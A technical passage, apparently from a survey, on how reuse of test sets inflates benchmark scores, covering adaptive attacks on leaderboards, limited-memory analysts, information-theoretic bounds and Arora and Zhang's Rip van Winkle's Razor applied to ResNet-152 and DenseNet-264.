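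Feldman and colleagues also designed an attack that submits random answers and then combines them, giving more weight to those with higher scores. With k scores on a test set of n examples and m classes, the attack raises measured accuracy above chance by at least the order of √(k/n)/m. If such an attack can do no better, as they conjecture, the number of scores needed for a given gain grows with the square of m. In their simulations on 100,000 random labels, that number grew roughly as m^1.2 to m^1.3.

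The bound itself says little about ImageNet. With the constants from the proof, 1,000 scores on 50,000 examples could still add up to 43 points. Feldman and colleagues' experiments are more informative. They attacked the 50,000 ImageNet pictures using the output of a network with 75.1% accuracy, and averaged the gains over ten attempts with 5,200 scores each:

| Attack | Gain in test accuracy (points) |
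|---|---|
| Start from the network's probabilities for all 1,000 classes | 0.42 |
| Also change answers only on the 10,000 pictures where the network is least confident | 1.44 |
| Also choose only between the network's two most likely classes | 3.0 |

By comparison, the simple majority vote, starting from random guesses, would gain about ten points from 5,200 scores on a two-class test of the same size.

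Arora and Zhang object that the theorem concerns an unnatural distribution and that its relevance to real data sets such as ImageNet is unclear. Real researchers start with some knowledge of the labels. Feldman and colleagues suggest counting only the difficult examples as n and only the plausible labels for them as m. By that count, much of the protection disappears as models improve. The correct class was already among the network's two most likely classes for 85.3% of pictures, and restricting the attack to those two doubled its gain.

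A two-class test gets no protection, because the worst-case overfitting is again of order √(k/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. The ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10 raise the bound on the number of queries needed to overfit only about fivefold. The number of classes also makes no difference when someone picks the best of many finished models, because how much a score varies by chance depends on the model's accuracy and the size of the test set.

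### Researchers with limited memory

The worst-case analyst remembers every earlier score and can use any of them at any time. In *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Zrnic and Hardt (2019) describe more realistic analysts by what they carry over from one round to the next, which they call the analyst's state, h. After each answer a, the analyst updates h by a rule ψ and chooses the next question from the new state alone.

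A progressive analyst gives more weight to recent results. Formally, for any two states h and h′ and any answer a,

‖ψ(h, a) − ψ(h′, a)‖ ≤ λ ‖h − h′‖,

where λ is between 0 and 1. Two analysts who start with different impressions and then receive the same answers become more alike with every round. With λ = 0.5, less than a thousandth of the original difference remains after ten rounds.

Zrnic and Hardt also assume that states are rounded, since computers store a limited number of digits and people usually look only at the first few. A small enough difference therefore disappears completely, and the next question depends only on the most recent answers. This limits the number of questions the analyst could ask, however long the process has been running. If the analyst asks d questions in each of t rounds, there is a way to answer them with an error of order √(K d log t / n), apart from further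 logarithms. Here K is proportional to

log(1/(1 − λ)) / log(1/λ).

This ratio is 1 for λ = 0.5, about 22 for λ = 0.9 and about 460 for λ = 0.99. For a fixed λ, the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. As λ approaches 1, the guarantee weakens to the worst case for exact scores.

A conservative analyst instead anchors on early results, so each new answer changes the state less than the one before. If the influence of new answers shrinks by a constant factor each round, the error again grows only slowly with t. But this result relies on adding noise to the answers, which public benchmarks don't do.

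Arora and Zhang argue that the gaps are small because models can be described in few bits. They call the limited-memory explanation an interesting hypothesis but "ultimately untestable", and add that it offers no guidance on how to avoid or detect overfitting.

A further difficulty is that the state includes the code and models researchers build on, as well as what they remember. The researcher who reverses 1% of the answers at a time needs to remember only the current classifier and its score, but that classifier still contains the luck from every earlier round. Similarly, researchers may forget old scores quickly while their code preserves the choices those scores led to, a practice that anchoring describes better than recency does.

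### Responding only to clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's Ladder protects a leaderboard by changing the score it reports only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. As Allouah and Duchi describe the argument, researchers who respond mainly to convincing improvements follow the same rule. They see the scores of failed models but ignore them, so those scores cannot influence later designs. The required test set size then grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, as it does for models fixed in advance.

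How well this works depends on how large an improvement the researcher requires before keeping a change. In the example of reversing 1% of the answers, the difference in score between the old and new classifiers has a standard error of about 0.1 points on 10,000 test examples. The following figures show how much the score rises by luck alone in 1,000 attempts when the required improvement is larger.

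| Improvement required | Approximate inflation after 1,000 attempts (points) |
|---|---|
| Any | 8 |
| More than one standard error | 6 |
| More than two standard errors | 2.5 |
| More than three standard errors | less than 0.5 |

A threshold of one standard error prevents only a quarter of the damage, while a threshold of three prevents nearly all of it. Practice is often less strict than either, as in the PyTorch example that keeps whichever checkpoint scores highest. Researchers may be stricter about which published designs they adopt, but nobody has measured the threshold they use.

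### Several rankings at once

The implicit Ladder also depends on a single ranking. Many benchmarks for language models combine several tasks, and users may weight them differently. A model that sets no record overall can still be the best for someone who cares mostly about one task. Allouah and Duchi show that these different weightings can undo the Ladder's protection.

They describe each model by its list of errors on the different criteria. Suppose three models arrive in this order:

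| Model | Error on task 1 | Error on task 2 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

On a leaderboard that ranks models by average error, B beats A by 0.1, and C does not improve on B. But for a user who cares only about task 2, C beats B by 0.3. If both weightings are allowed, each new model beats the previous best by at least 0.1 under one of them.

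Allouah and Duchi call the maximum length of such a sequence the frontier capacity. It depends on the number of criteria, the weightings users may choose and the margin by which each new model must win. With one criterion and a margin of 0.1, errors can fall by that amount at most ten times, so the capacity is 11. If users may combine the criteria in any proportions, the capacity can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

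A large capacity is harmful because every new winner reveals a score. In their proof, Allouah and Duchi add a small effect to each model in such a sequence, which depends on the answer to a question about the hidden examples. The effect is too small to change who wins, so the model becomes the best under its weighting as planned, and its reported score gives away the answer. An analyst can then ask as many adaptive questions as the sequence has models. At a fixed accuracy, the test size required for k submissions is of

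- order log k for any fixed number of criteria, and
- order √k once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k.

Between these cases, the number of extra test examples needed because of adaptivity rises exponentially with the number of criteria. For a million submissions, the natural logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000. Announcing only the name of an approximately best model, without scores, does not remove the √k requirement. Restricting the weightings helps, because if users can compare models on only one criterion at a time, it takes about k criteria to reach the √k requirement.

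Allouah and Duchi then attacked four language-model benchmarks using stored answers. For each benchmark, they chose two models with complementary strengths and created thousands of "routers", each of which sends every question to one of the two models at random. The final router sends each question to the model that most of the apparently successful routers had chosen. They repeated the attack 250 times on each benchmark, each time randomly splitting the questions into a reused set and a held-out set.

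The study compared two kinds of feedback. With single-score feedback, the attacker sees a router's overall score only if that score sets a new record. With task-level feedback, the attacker sees a router's scores on all tasks unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. A final router counts as a false winner if it ranks first against the real models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

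| Benchmark | Tasks or categories | Reused questions | Score gap, task-level (points) | Score gap, single-score (points) | False winners, task-level | False winners, single-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.36 | 3.86 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100% | 61.2% |
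| Average | | | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

*The score gap is the largest difference during the attack between the best published score and the best held-out score. The figures are 90th percentiles over the 250 trials. The attacks used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others.*

No final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial. On HELM Capabilities, the attacker saw scores for an average of about 1,018 random routers with task-level feedback, but only about two with single-score feedback.

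The single-score results are also poor, partly because there are only 204 questions. With so few, two random sets can easily differ by several points without any adaptation. The difference between the two kinds of feedback is better evidence, because both attacks used the same routers and splits.

Requiring a clear margin helped less with task-level feedback. On HELM Capabilities, when a router had to beat every earlier submission by more than 0.5 points under some weighting, 66.8% of trials still produced a false winner, compared with 8.4% for single-score feedback with the same margin. Larger margins reduced the rates further but could hide real improvements.

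Allouah and Duchi stress that they have shown a vulnerability but have not shown how often it affects ordinary development. Developers trying to improve a model do not submit 32,768 random routers, and the models they do submit may be too similar to produce a long series of different winners. But ImageNet's good record is weak evidence about benchmarks that report a score for every task, because ImageNet researchers mostly compare a single accuracy figure.

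### Telling the explanations apart

Most of these explanations are compatible. Mania and colleagues expect that several of them together explain the evidence, and their similarity bound can be combined with the Ladder's bound. The recency explanation fits less well with the others, because the copying that probably makes models similar also keeps old choices in use.

Fregonara and colleagues' tuning experiment distinguishes between some of these explanations. No configuration depended on an earlier score, so neither limited memory nor the implicit Ladder could have reduced the gain. The gain on CIFAR-10 was still less than half of what equally good models with independent errors would have produced. Similar mistakes across the models, or differences in their quality, can explain the shortfall.

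Each explanation also predicts where the damage should be larger:

- If similarity is what protects test sets, the adaptivity gap should grow when researchers try very different kinds of models on the same examples.
- If the number of classes matters, two-class tests should show larger gaps than many-class tests of the same size and with the same amount of reuse.
- If limited memory matters, an automatic search that can use its whole history of scores should overfit more than one that sees only the latest few.
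- If the implicit Ladder matters, hiding small improvements from developers should change little, while showing them detailed task scores should increase the gap.

The existing replications were not designed to test these predictions. They compare benchmarks that differ in size, number of classes and years of use at once, and most of the gaps they found are too small to tell apart from sampling error or a change in the data. A controlled experiment could vary one factor at a time and measure the gap on a large hidden set drawn from the same source.

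## Measuring in bits how much of a test set has been revealed

Limited memory and the implicit Ladder would both keep test scores accurate because little of what the scores reveal about the particular test examples would reach later models. Information theory measures that amount in bits, and a theorem gives a limit on the adaptivity gap based on the number of bits.

### Mutual information

Mutual information is the number of bits that one random quantity reveals about another. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Here the two quantities are the test set S, a random draw from the population, and the model W that the research produces:

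I(S; W) = Σ p(s, w) log [ p(s, w) / (p(s) p(w)) ]

In this sum over all possible test sets and models, p(s, w) is the probability that the draw gives test set s and the research then leads to model w. The product p(s) p(w) is what that probability would be if the test set had no influence on the research. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. One bit is 0.693 nats.

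The mutual information between the model and the test set is zero if the researchers would have built the same model whatever the test set contained. The calculation treats the training data as fixed, so a model can store every training picture and still contain no information about the test set.

### From bits to percentage points

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, used mutual information to limit the bias of any estimate that an analyst selects after looking at the data. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extended the result to infinitely many possible models. For a model that is either right or wrong on each of n test examples, the limit is

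average adaptivity gap ≤ √( I / (2n) ),

with I in nats. The average is over all the test sets that could have come out of the draw.

The proof compares the real situation with an imaginary one in which the researchers build the same model but test it on a fresh test set of the same size.

1. On the fresh test set, the average gap is zero and large gaps are rare. In the form the proof needs, the average of e^(λ · gap) is at most e^(λ²/8n) for any number λ.
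2. Mutual information measures how far the real pairing of test set and model departs from the imaginary one. By a standard theorem, the real average of any quantity F is at most I plus the logarithm of the imaginary average of e^F.
3. Taking λ times the gap as F gives λ · (average gap) ≤ I + λ²/8n.
4. Dividing by λ and choosing λ = √(8nI), which makes the right-hand side as small as possible, gives √(I/2n).

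As a rule of thumb, a gap of t has a probability of about exp(−2nt²) on fresh data, so making such a gap typical takes about 2nt² nats of information.

| Bits of mutual information | Largest average gap, 10,000 examples (points) | Largest average gap, 50,000 examples (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 18.6 | 8.3 |

The limit grows with the square root of the number of bits, so the first few bits raise it most. On 10,000 examples, about three bits allow a gap of one point.

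### What a leaderboard reveals

A score on 10,000 examples reaches the upper limit of 13.3 bits only if every possible score is equally likely, but most scores are very unlikely for any given model. A model with a population accuracy of 95% makes about 500 errors, with a standard deviation of about 22 across test sets. A normal distribution with standard deviation s, rounded to whole numbers, has an entropy of about log₂(4.13s) bits, which is 6.5 bits here.

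These 6.5 bits are all sampling noise. The researcher also learns from the score roughly how good the model is, but any other test set would show the same, so this reveals nothing specific to this one. Russo and Zou distinguish the signal in a data set, which a replication would preserve, from the noise, which would change. They call the use of the noise "bad information usage".

If 100 models make unrelated mistakes, their scores reveal about 650 bits in total, which permits an average gap of 15 points. Less detailed feedback reveals less:

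| Feedback on each of 100 models | Total bits | Largest average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score, counting every possible value | 1,329 | 21.5 |
| Exact score | 650 | 15.0 |
| Score rounded to 0.1 points | 320 | 10.5 |
| Only whether the model sets a new record | 21 | 2.7 |

*For 10,000 test examples. The last three rows assume models with 95% accuracy and unrelated mistakes.*

Real models make similar mistakes, but this hardly lowers the total. With the similarity that Mania and colleagues measured on ImageNet, the 100 exact scores would still reveal about 590 bits.

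### Why the ceiling is far above the damage

Suppose a researcher sees the exact test scores of 100 equally good models and publishes the best one. Those scores contain enough information to allow a gap of up to 15 points between the published score and the model's true accuracy, but the actual gap averages about 0.5 points.

Most of the difference arises because the researcher uses little of the information. The published model is one of 100, so the choice contains at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, and the limit falls to 1.5 points. The general formula also allows for scores that vary as much as those of a model with 50% accuracy. For normally distributed scores with the correct standard error of 0.22 points, Russo and Zou's bound is 0.7 points. They note that this version becomes nearly exact as the number of models grows.

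Information about a test set can also be harmless because it is unrelated to the chosen model's errors. Suppose a researcher tests one model and uses the last digit of its error count to choose among ten other finished models, whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. The choice contains 3.3 bits of information about the test set, so the bound allows an average gap of up to 1.1 points. The actual average gap is zero, because the digit doesn't help predict the chosen model's score. Russo and Zou use a similar example to show that their bound can be loose.

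Real differences in quality reduce the number of bits further. When two designs are equally good, choosing the one with the higher score reveals one bit about the test set. If one is better by three standard errors of the difference, it scores higher on nearly every possible test set, and the choice reveals only about 0.015 bits. A hundred such choices would reveal about 1.5 bits. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 estimates, one with a higher true mean than the rest, and found that the information and the bias both fell as that estimate's advantage grew.

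### Guarantees for a single test set

Mutual information limits the average gap over possible test sets, but a benchmark's users have only one. Suppose the labels of a two-class test with 10,000 examples are coin flips. All the labels leak to a researcher with 1% probability, and otherwise none do. The mutual information is 1% of 10,000, or 100 bits. The average gap is 0.5 points, well below the 5.9 that the bound allows for 100 bits. But if the labels leak, the gap is 50 points.

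Dwork and colleagues introduced a stricter measure, max-information, to rule out such cases. It is the smallest number k for which

P(S = s | W = w) ≤ 2^k · P(S = s)

for every possible test set s and model w. In other words, seeing the model never makes any test set more than 2^k times as likely as before. It follows that a misleading score is at most 2^k times as likely as it would be on fresh data.

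In the leak example, the max-information is 10,000 bits, because one possible outcome reveals everything. Dwork and colleagues therefore also define an approximate version that can exclude outcomes with a small total probability β. Setting β = 1% excludes the leak, so the approximate max-information is zero.

The two measures give very different guarantees for the same number of bits. With 100 bits of max-information and 10,000 examples, the gap stays below 6.0 points with 95% probability. With 100 bits of mutual information, Smith's bound at the same probability is 26 points. The bound is weaker because mutual information is an average, and an average of 100 bits could mean about 2,000 bits in one case out of 20 and almost none in the others.

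*Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) describes this as a drawback of mutual information. *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (2016) shows how to convert a limit on mutual information into one on max-information. Smith notes that for many algorithms, the approximate max-information is close to the mutual information.

The simplest way to limit max-information is to count the different values the feedback can take. If there are N, the approximate max-information is at most log₂(N/β). For the 100 exact scores and β = 5%, this is 1,329 bits plus about four more. The cruder count in the table above therefore gives a guarantee for a single test set, whereas the 650 bits limit only the average.

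### Adding up the cost of successive uses

Both measures add up over repeated use, even when researchers choose each new model in response to earlier scores. For mutual information, the total is the sum of what each score reveals beyond the earlier ones, so submitting the same model again adds nothing. For approximate max-information, Dwork and colleagues proved that the bits and the ignored probabilities both add up.

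Russo and Zou suggest treating the total as an information budget. An organiser decides how large a gap is acceptable, subtracts the bits each answer reveals from the resulting budget, and stops answering when it runs out. On 10,000 examples, accepting a gap of five points gives a budget of 72 bits, enough for 11 exact scores of models with 95% accuracy. Accepting a gap of one point gives 2.9 bits, less than half of what a single score reveals. Thresholdout's budget is cruder because it counts only answers that reveal a disagreement between training and holdout accuracy.

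Adding noise makes the budget last longer. If both the score and the added noise are normally distributed, one noisy score reveals

½ log₂(1 + r) bits,

where r is the variance of the score divided by the variance of the noise. In the majority-vote example, noise of 5.6 points cuts the cost of a random classifier's score from 7.7 bits to 0.006. A thousand such scores then reveal 5.7 bits and permit a gap of 1.4 points, close to the 0.9 points that the vote would actually gain. Russo and Zou also describe a scheme that increases the noise as the questions continue, so that early answers stay accurate. For normally distributed estimates, its error after k questions is of order k^(1/4)/√n, the same rate that Bassily and colleagues proved using privacy.

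*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies similar accounting to AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves. In each round, a language model proposes up to eight changes, and the only feedback from the test set is which change, if any, the system accepted. The paper's method, REUSE, divides the permitted probability of error among all possible acceptance histories, so it requires stronger evidence for a change as the search continues. Three acceptances in 200 rounds can occur in about 670 million ways, or about 29 bits.

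They tested the method on a classification task with 2,000 test examples and measured the true improvement on 50,000 others. REUSE accepted 3.2 changes per run on average, and the test set overstated the final improvement by 0.05 ± 0.12 points. A rule that accepted the highest-scoring change overstated it by 0.43 ± 0.11 points. On 2,000 examples, 29 bits would allow an average gap of up to about seven points, again far more than the measured gap. Sun and colleagues say that future versions could return more detailed feedback, such as rounded scores, if they accounted for the information it contains.

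### Bits revealed and bits retained

How much of a test set has been revealed could mean either the information about it in the transcript (the full record of the feedback that researchers received) or the information about it that remains in a finished model. Processing cannot add information, so if researchers know the test set only through the transcript, a model can retain at most as many bits about it as the transcript revealed, and may retain far fewer.

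A researcher could see the exact scores of 10,000 models, ignore them all and publish a design chosen beforehand. At 6.5 bits per score, the transcript could contain up to 65,000 bits, and the formula would then give a maximum gap of 150 points, which is meaningless. The published model retains zero bits of the transcript, so its score is as reliable as if nobody had used the test set before.

A second researcher, the one in the earlier coin-flip example who learns which label is more common and always gives it, learns a single bit and exploits it fully. On 10,000 examples, this inflates the score by 0.4 points on average, out of the 0.6 that one bit permits. On 100 examples, the same bit would inflate the score by about four points.

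Researchers who use the same scores can also retain different amounts of information. The scores of 1,000 random classifiers on a two-class test of 10,000 examples contain about 7,700 bits. A contestant who submits the best classifier retains at most 10 bits, which limits the gap to 1.9 points, and the actual gap is 1.6. A contestant who combines all the classifiers in a majority vote uses one bit from each score, whether it was above 50%. These 1,000 bits limit the gap to 18.6 points, and the actual gap is 10.0. In both cases, the limit from the retained bits is within a factor of two of the actual gap, while the limit from the transcript is 52 points.

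Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use the same distinction to explain why benchmarks have held up. A researcher may see many scores, but the strategy they end up with is often a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network and a training schedule. The finished model can then depend on the test set much less than the length of the transcript suggests.

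### Whether a test set can be 10% used up

It would be convenient to say that researchers have used up a certain percentage of a test set. A percentage needs a total to divide by, and there are several reasonable candidates. For the 650 bits from the example of 100 models, they give:

| Total | Bits | Share used by 650 bits |
|---|---|---|
| All labels of a ten-class test with 10,000 examples | 33,219 | 2% |
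| Budget for an average gap of at most five points | 72 | about 900% |
| Budget for an average gap of at most one point | 2.9 | about 22,500% |

The share of labels is misleading because a tiny part of the information in the labels is enough to produce a gap of several points. The budgets are easier to interpret, but they depend on how much error the user will tolerate. If a budget is exceeded, the theorem no longer guarantees the chosen accuracy, though the scores may still be correct.

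The number of bits used is just as ambiguous, because it can mean the bits revealed so far or the bits a particular model retains. The number revealed can only increase, but the number retained can fall to zero if the next team starts afresh without relying on earlier scores. The same test set can therefore be unreliable for one new model and reliable for another at the same time.

Mutual information is also a property of a research procedure across all possible test sets, so it can't be calculated from a single test set and a single model. Calculating it for CIFAR-10 would require knowing which models researchers would have built if its creators had drawn a different 10,000 pictures. A percentage is well defined only when the research procedure, population and tolerance are specified, and even then it measures lost guarantees rather than actual bias.

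### What researchers carry in their heads

When the procedure is a computer program, researchers can rerun it on other data. Russo and Zou did this with least angle regression, a method that selects variables one at a time. They ran it on resampled data to estimate how much information its choices used. They then compared this estimate with the bias, which they knew because they had generated the data. Both the estimate and the bias fell as the signal in the data grew stronger.

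Nobody can rerun decades of human research. Public records omit most unsuccessful experiments, and even a complete record would show only what researchers saw, not what they remembered or how it affected their next idea. Asking them would not reliably fill in the rest, because they may not know which score made them abandon an approach or trust a particular setting.

The number of scores someone remembers is also a poor measure of how much they have learned about the test set. Russo and Zou point out that a plot may show every data point, but an analyst takes only a few prominent features from it. If those features would look the same in almost any sample, they contain almost no information about this one. A researcher who concludes from hundreds of experiments that deeper networks work better may have learned practically nothing about the particular test pictures, while someone who remembers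 that one setting scored 0.1 points higher than another may have retained nearly one bit of information about them.

Bertran and colleagues note that AI research agents avoid this difficulty because they can be reset. A fresh agent knows nothing about an earlier agent's experiments except what is in its instructions, so an experimenter can control exactly what passes from one to the next. With people, an outsider can only set upper limits. The limit given by the transcript is usually far too high. A short description of the finished model can give a much lower one if someone who has never seen the test scores could rebuild the model from it.

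## Counting the bits in a published recipe: Rip van Winkle's Razor

Arora and Zhang turned this idea into an upper limit on a published model's population error by counting the bits needed to explain how to rebuild the finished model. The limit does not depend on how many models researchers tested along the way. For ImageNet, Arora (2021) cited an estimate of 10 to 100 million in *Compression Approaches to Generalization Questions in Deep Learning*, a talk given on the day the paper appeared. With 10 million exact scores on 50,000 pictures, the worst-case formula √(k/n) gives 14, or 1,400 percentage points, which is too large to limit anything.

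The obvious ways of counting those bits don't work. ResNet-34, a fairly small image network, has about 20 million parameters, so even at one bit per parameter, the count would be 400 times the number of test pictures. The program that trained the network is shorter, but it uses software libraries written after ImageNet's evaluation pictures came out. Arora argues that ImageNet scores may have influenced those libraries, so their length would have to be counted too.

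### A referee who slept through the research

A scientific paper should describe its method well enough for a referee to reproduce the result. How long the description has to be depends on what the referee already knows, so Arora and Zhang imagine one with two properties:

- An *informed* referee knows everything that anyone knew up to the moment the test set was created.
- An *unbiased* referee knows nothing that anyone has discovered since.

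"Rip van Winkle's Razor" names its referee after the man in the American story who falls asleep for twenty years. For ImageNet, the referee's knowledge stops in 2012. A model's description length is the number of bits in the shortest message that would let the referee reproduce the model's result using the public training data.

An uninformed referee would need a much longer message. A referee who had never learned calculus, for example, would need a textbook first, and the textbook's bits would be unrelated to the test set.

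The guarantee would be false without an unbiased referee. If the referee had read everything published up to today, the message "train the usual network" might be enough, and it contains very few bits. But researchers kept that network after years of comparing scores on the same test pictures, so the referee would already have the information about the test set that the message left out.

Arora and Zhang illustrate the difference with two training techniques. Momentum makes each training step continue partly in the direction of earlier steps. Researchers had studied it well before 2012, so the referee understands "Train with momentum 0.9". Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, dates from 2015. It may have become popular because it raises scores on well-known test sets, so the message has to define it in full.

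### From message length to a margin

The simplest version of the theorem follows from Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. Let N be the number of test examples.

1. There are 2^k different messages of k bits. The referee would respond to each one with a particular model or with none, so at most 2^k models have a k-bit description.
2. The referee knows nothing about the test set, so this list of models doesn't depend on which examples the test set contains.
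3. For any one model on the list, the probability that the test error is at least t below the population error is at most exp(−2Nt²).
4. The probability that this happens to any model on the list is at most 2^k exp(−2Nt²).

Setting the last expression equal to δ, the permitted probability of error, gives

t = √( (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2N) ),

which is of order √(k/N). Researchers may choose their message after years of testing, because the margin covers every message they could have sent. For 426 bits, 50,000 pictures and 95% confidence, it is 5.5 percentage points and covers 2^426 models, or about 10^128.

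Arora and Zhang call this result folklore and improve it in two ways. Their theorem allows messages of any length up to a maximum of C bits, so nobody has to fix the length beforehand. It also takes into account that the scores of accurate models vary less by chance than those of models near 50%. With probability at least 1 − δ, the population error of every model that the referee could build is at most p\*, where

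p\* = p̂ + √( 2 ln 2 · p\*(1 − p\*) · (k + log₂(C/δ)) / N ).

Here p̂ is the model's test error and k is its description length. The population error p\*, which nobody can observe, appears on both sides because the size of the chance variation depends on it. One way to solve the equation is to start with a safe guess for p\*, such as 50%, and put it into the right-hand side. This gives a better upper limit, and the step is repeated with each new limit until the number stops changing, which is called a fixed point.

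Arora and Zhang set C to 5,000 and δ to 0.05. The term log₂(C/δ) then adds 16.6 bits to every message, 12.3 for the freedom to choose its length and 4.3 for the confidence level.

### Counting English, equations and diagrams

The messages combine three kinds of expression. For English, Arora and Zhang try two rules, one of which counts each character as 1 bit. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that written English contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, because readers can often predict the next letter. Recent language models compress Wikipedia articles to at most 0.99 bits per character.

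The other rule counts each word as 10 bits. It is based on Simplified Technical English, a restricted language for aircraft maintenance manuals. That language has 875 approved general words, and 10 bits are enough to identify any one of them. Arora and Zhang think a vocabulary this small could also be enough for deep learning, because training a network is "at least as simple as flying a commercial jetliner". They have written only part of such a vocabulary.

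They turn each equation into a diagram and count the bits needed to specify it. Batch normalisation applies this formula to the signal x at each unit of the network:

BN(x) = b + g · (x − μ) / √(σ² + 0.01)

The mean μ and variance σ² come from the current batch of training pictures, and the network learns b and g. Arora and Zhang's diagram has seven nodes for quantities, five for operations and 12 arrows between them. The cost is:

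- 60 bits for the arrows, with 4 bits each to identify a node and 1 bit for the order of the arguments
- 25 bits for the operations, with 5 bits each to choose from a list of 25
- 8 bits for the number 0.01.

The total is 93 bits, which "Rip van Winkle's Razor" rounds to about 100. The count omits one of the formula's six operations, which would add 5 bits.

Network designs are also diagrams. The referee's vocabulary has ten basic types of layer, so naming one takes 4 bits. Most of ResNet-152 consists of 50 blocks with three convolutional layers each. Repeating a block adds few bits because the message describes it once and then gives the number of copies in each of four groups (3, 8, 36 and 3). The whole network, from picture to answer, takes 86 bits: 20 for basic layers, 39 for settings such as the number of channels, and 27 for connections. Making every group ten times as long would add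 only about 13 bits.

### ResNet-152 and DenseNet-264

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-152. As a single model, it leaves the correct class out of its five best guesses for 4.49% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures (its top-5 error). The message for the referee covers batch normalisation, the network's design, its starting values, the random changes to training pictures, the training settings and the testing procedure. Arora and Zhang count 426 bits in it, assuming the referee already knows AlexNet.

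With these numbers, the constant part of the formula is

2 ln 2 × (426 + 16.6) / 50,000 = 0.01227,

and the equation becomes

p\* = 0.0449 + √( 0.01227 · p\*(1 − p\*) ).

Starting from 50%, successive rounds give 10.0%, 7.8%, 7.5% and 7.4%, and settle at 7.39%. With 95% confidence, the population error is therefore at most 7.39%, which is 2.9 points above the test error. If the designers had fixed the network before anyone used the test set, the same method would give a bound of 4.7%.

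For DenseNet-264, a description of 362 bits and a top-5 error of 5.29% give an upper limit of 8.08%. The 5.29% error comes from averaging the network's predictions over ten crops of each image. *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (2016) reports 6.12% for the same network with a single crop, so the description has to include the testing procedure.

Whether the referee may know AlexNet is debatable. Its designers submitted their paper by 1 June 2012, before that year's contest began, and wrote that they had developed the network on the 2010 data. If AlexNet is independent of the 2012 pictures, the message can omit the many procedures that later networks copied from it. Arora and Zhang calculate both versions:

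| Model | Rule for English | Bits, AlexNet known | Upper limit | Bits, AlexNet not known | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1 bit per character | 426 | 7.39% | 729 | 8.49% |
| ResNet-152 | 10 bits per word | 556 | 7.89% | 1,032 | 9.49% |
| DenseNet-264 | 1 bit per character | 362 | 8.08% | 741 | 9.55% |
| DenseNet-264 | 10 bits per word | 454 | 8.47% | 980 | 10.35% |

For ResNet-152, the least favourable count has 2.4 times as many bits as the most favourable, but it raises the limit by only 2.1 points. All eight limits are well below 15.3%, AlexNet's winning top-5 error in the 2012 contest. If the counts are right, the progress since AlexNet cannot have come from tuning to the evaluation pictures. The method can't confirm that ResNet-152 is better than DenseNet-264, because their test errors differ by only 0.8 points.

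### A code written afterwards

The code used to measure description length can be arbitrary here, as long as someone fixes it before the test set exists. The proof only counts messages and never assumes that simple models are better, so any list of 2^k models would do if someone had written it down in advance. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* makes the same point about this type of theorem, which doesn't depend on a special definition of simplicity, although it seems to. Critics often object that description lengths depend on an arbitrary code, and *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* discusses their complaint that a change of encoding can make complex things simple and simple things complex.

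Arora and Zhang wrote their code in 2021, when they already knew which networks they wanted to describe. They allow any compression method that the referee would understand, without counting its bits, as long as researchers use the same method for every paper. This rule prevents a code made to suit one paper, but it still allows one that suits all the designs that turned out to work on ImageNet.

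If Arora and Zhang had chosen the best of a million possible codes, naming their choice would take about 20 more bits and raise ResNet-152's limit from 7.39% to roughly 7.47%. This correction is small, but it is valid only if someone could have listed all million codes in 2012.

The estimate of 0.99 bits per character for English is more doubtful. It comes from a language model published in 2019, which a referee who fell asleep in 2012 could not use to decode anything. It is also an average for ordinary prose, while the messages are terse notes such as "resize its shorter side to 256", with few words that a reader could guess. Arora and Zhang expect technical writing to need fewer bits than Wikipedia articles, but they leave the measurement to future work.

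Arora's talk gives a much higher count, about 2,500 bits for a 190-word description of ResNet-34, or 13 bits per word. By the paper's theorem, a message of 2,500 bits would put ResNet-152's limit at 13.5%, still slightly below AlexNet's error.

### Gaps in the messages

The count is also too low if the message leaves out something the referee needs. Arora and Zhang do not report training a network from either message, and the messages differ from the published methods in several places:

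- He and colleagues resized each training picture so that its shorter side had a random length between 256 and 480 pixels. The message always uses 256.
- They lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of the training steps, whenever the error stopped improving. The message lowers it every 30 passes through the training data.
- They halved the resolution only at the start of a new group of blocks. Read literally, the message halves it in each of the 36 blocks of the longest group, which would reduce any picture to a single pixel long before the end.
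- The message for DenseNet-264 specifies 600,000 training steps, or about 120 passes through the data, but its designers trained for 90.

Corrections would be short, and another 100 bits would raise ResNet-152's limit to 7.77%. The more serious problem is that such gaps are easy to overlook. Arora and Zhang expect real referees to imagine how Rip van Winkle would understand a description. But a modern reader knows how a ResNet works and will correct the error about resolution without noticing, using knowledge from after 2012 that the message was supposed to supply.

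### Whether knowledge from 2012 is clean

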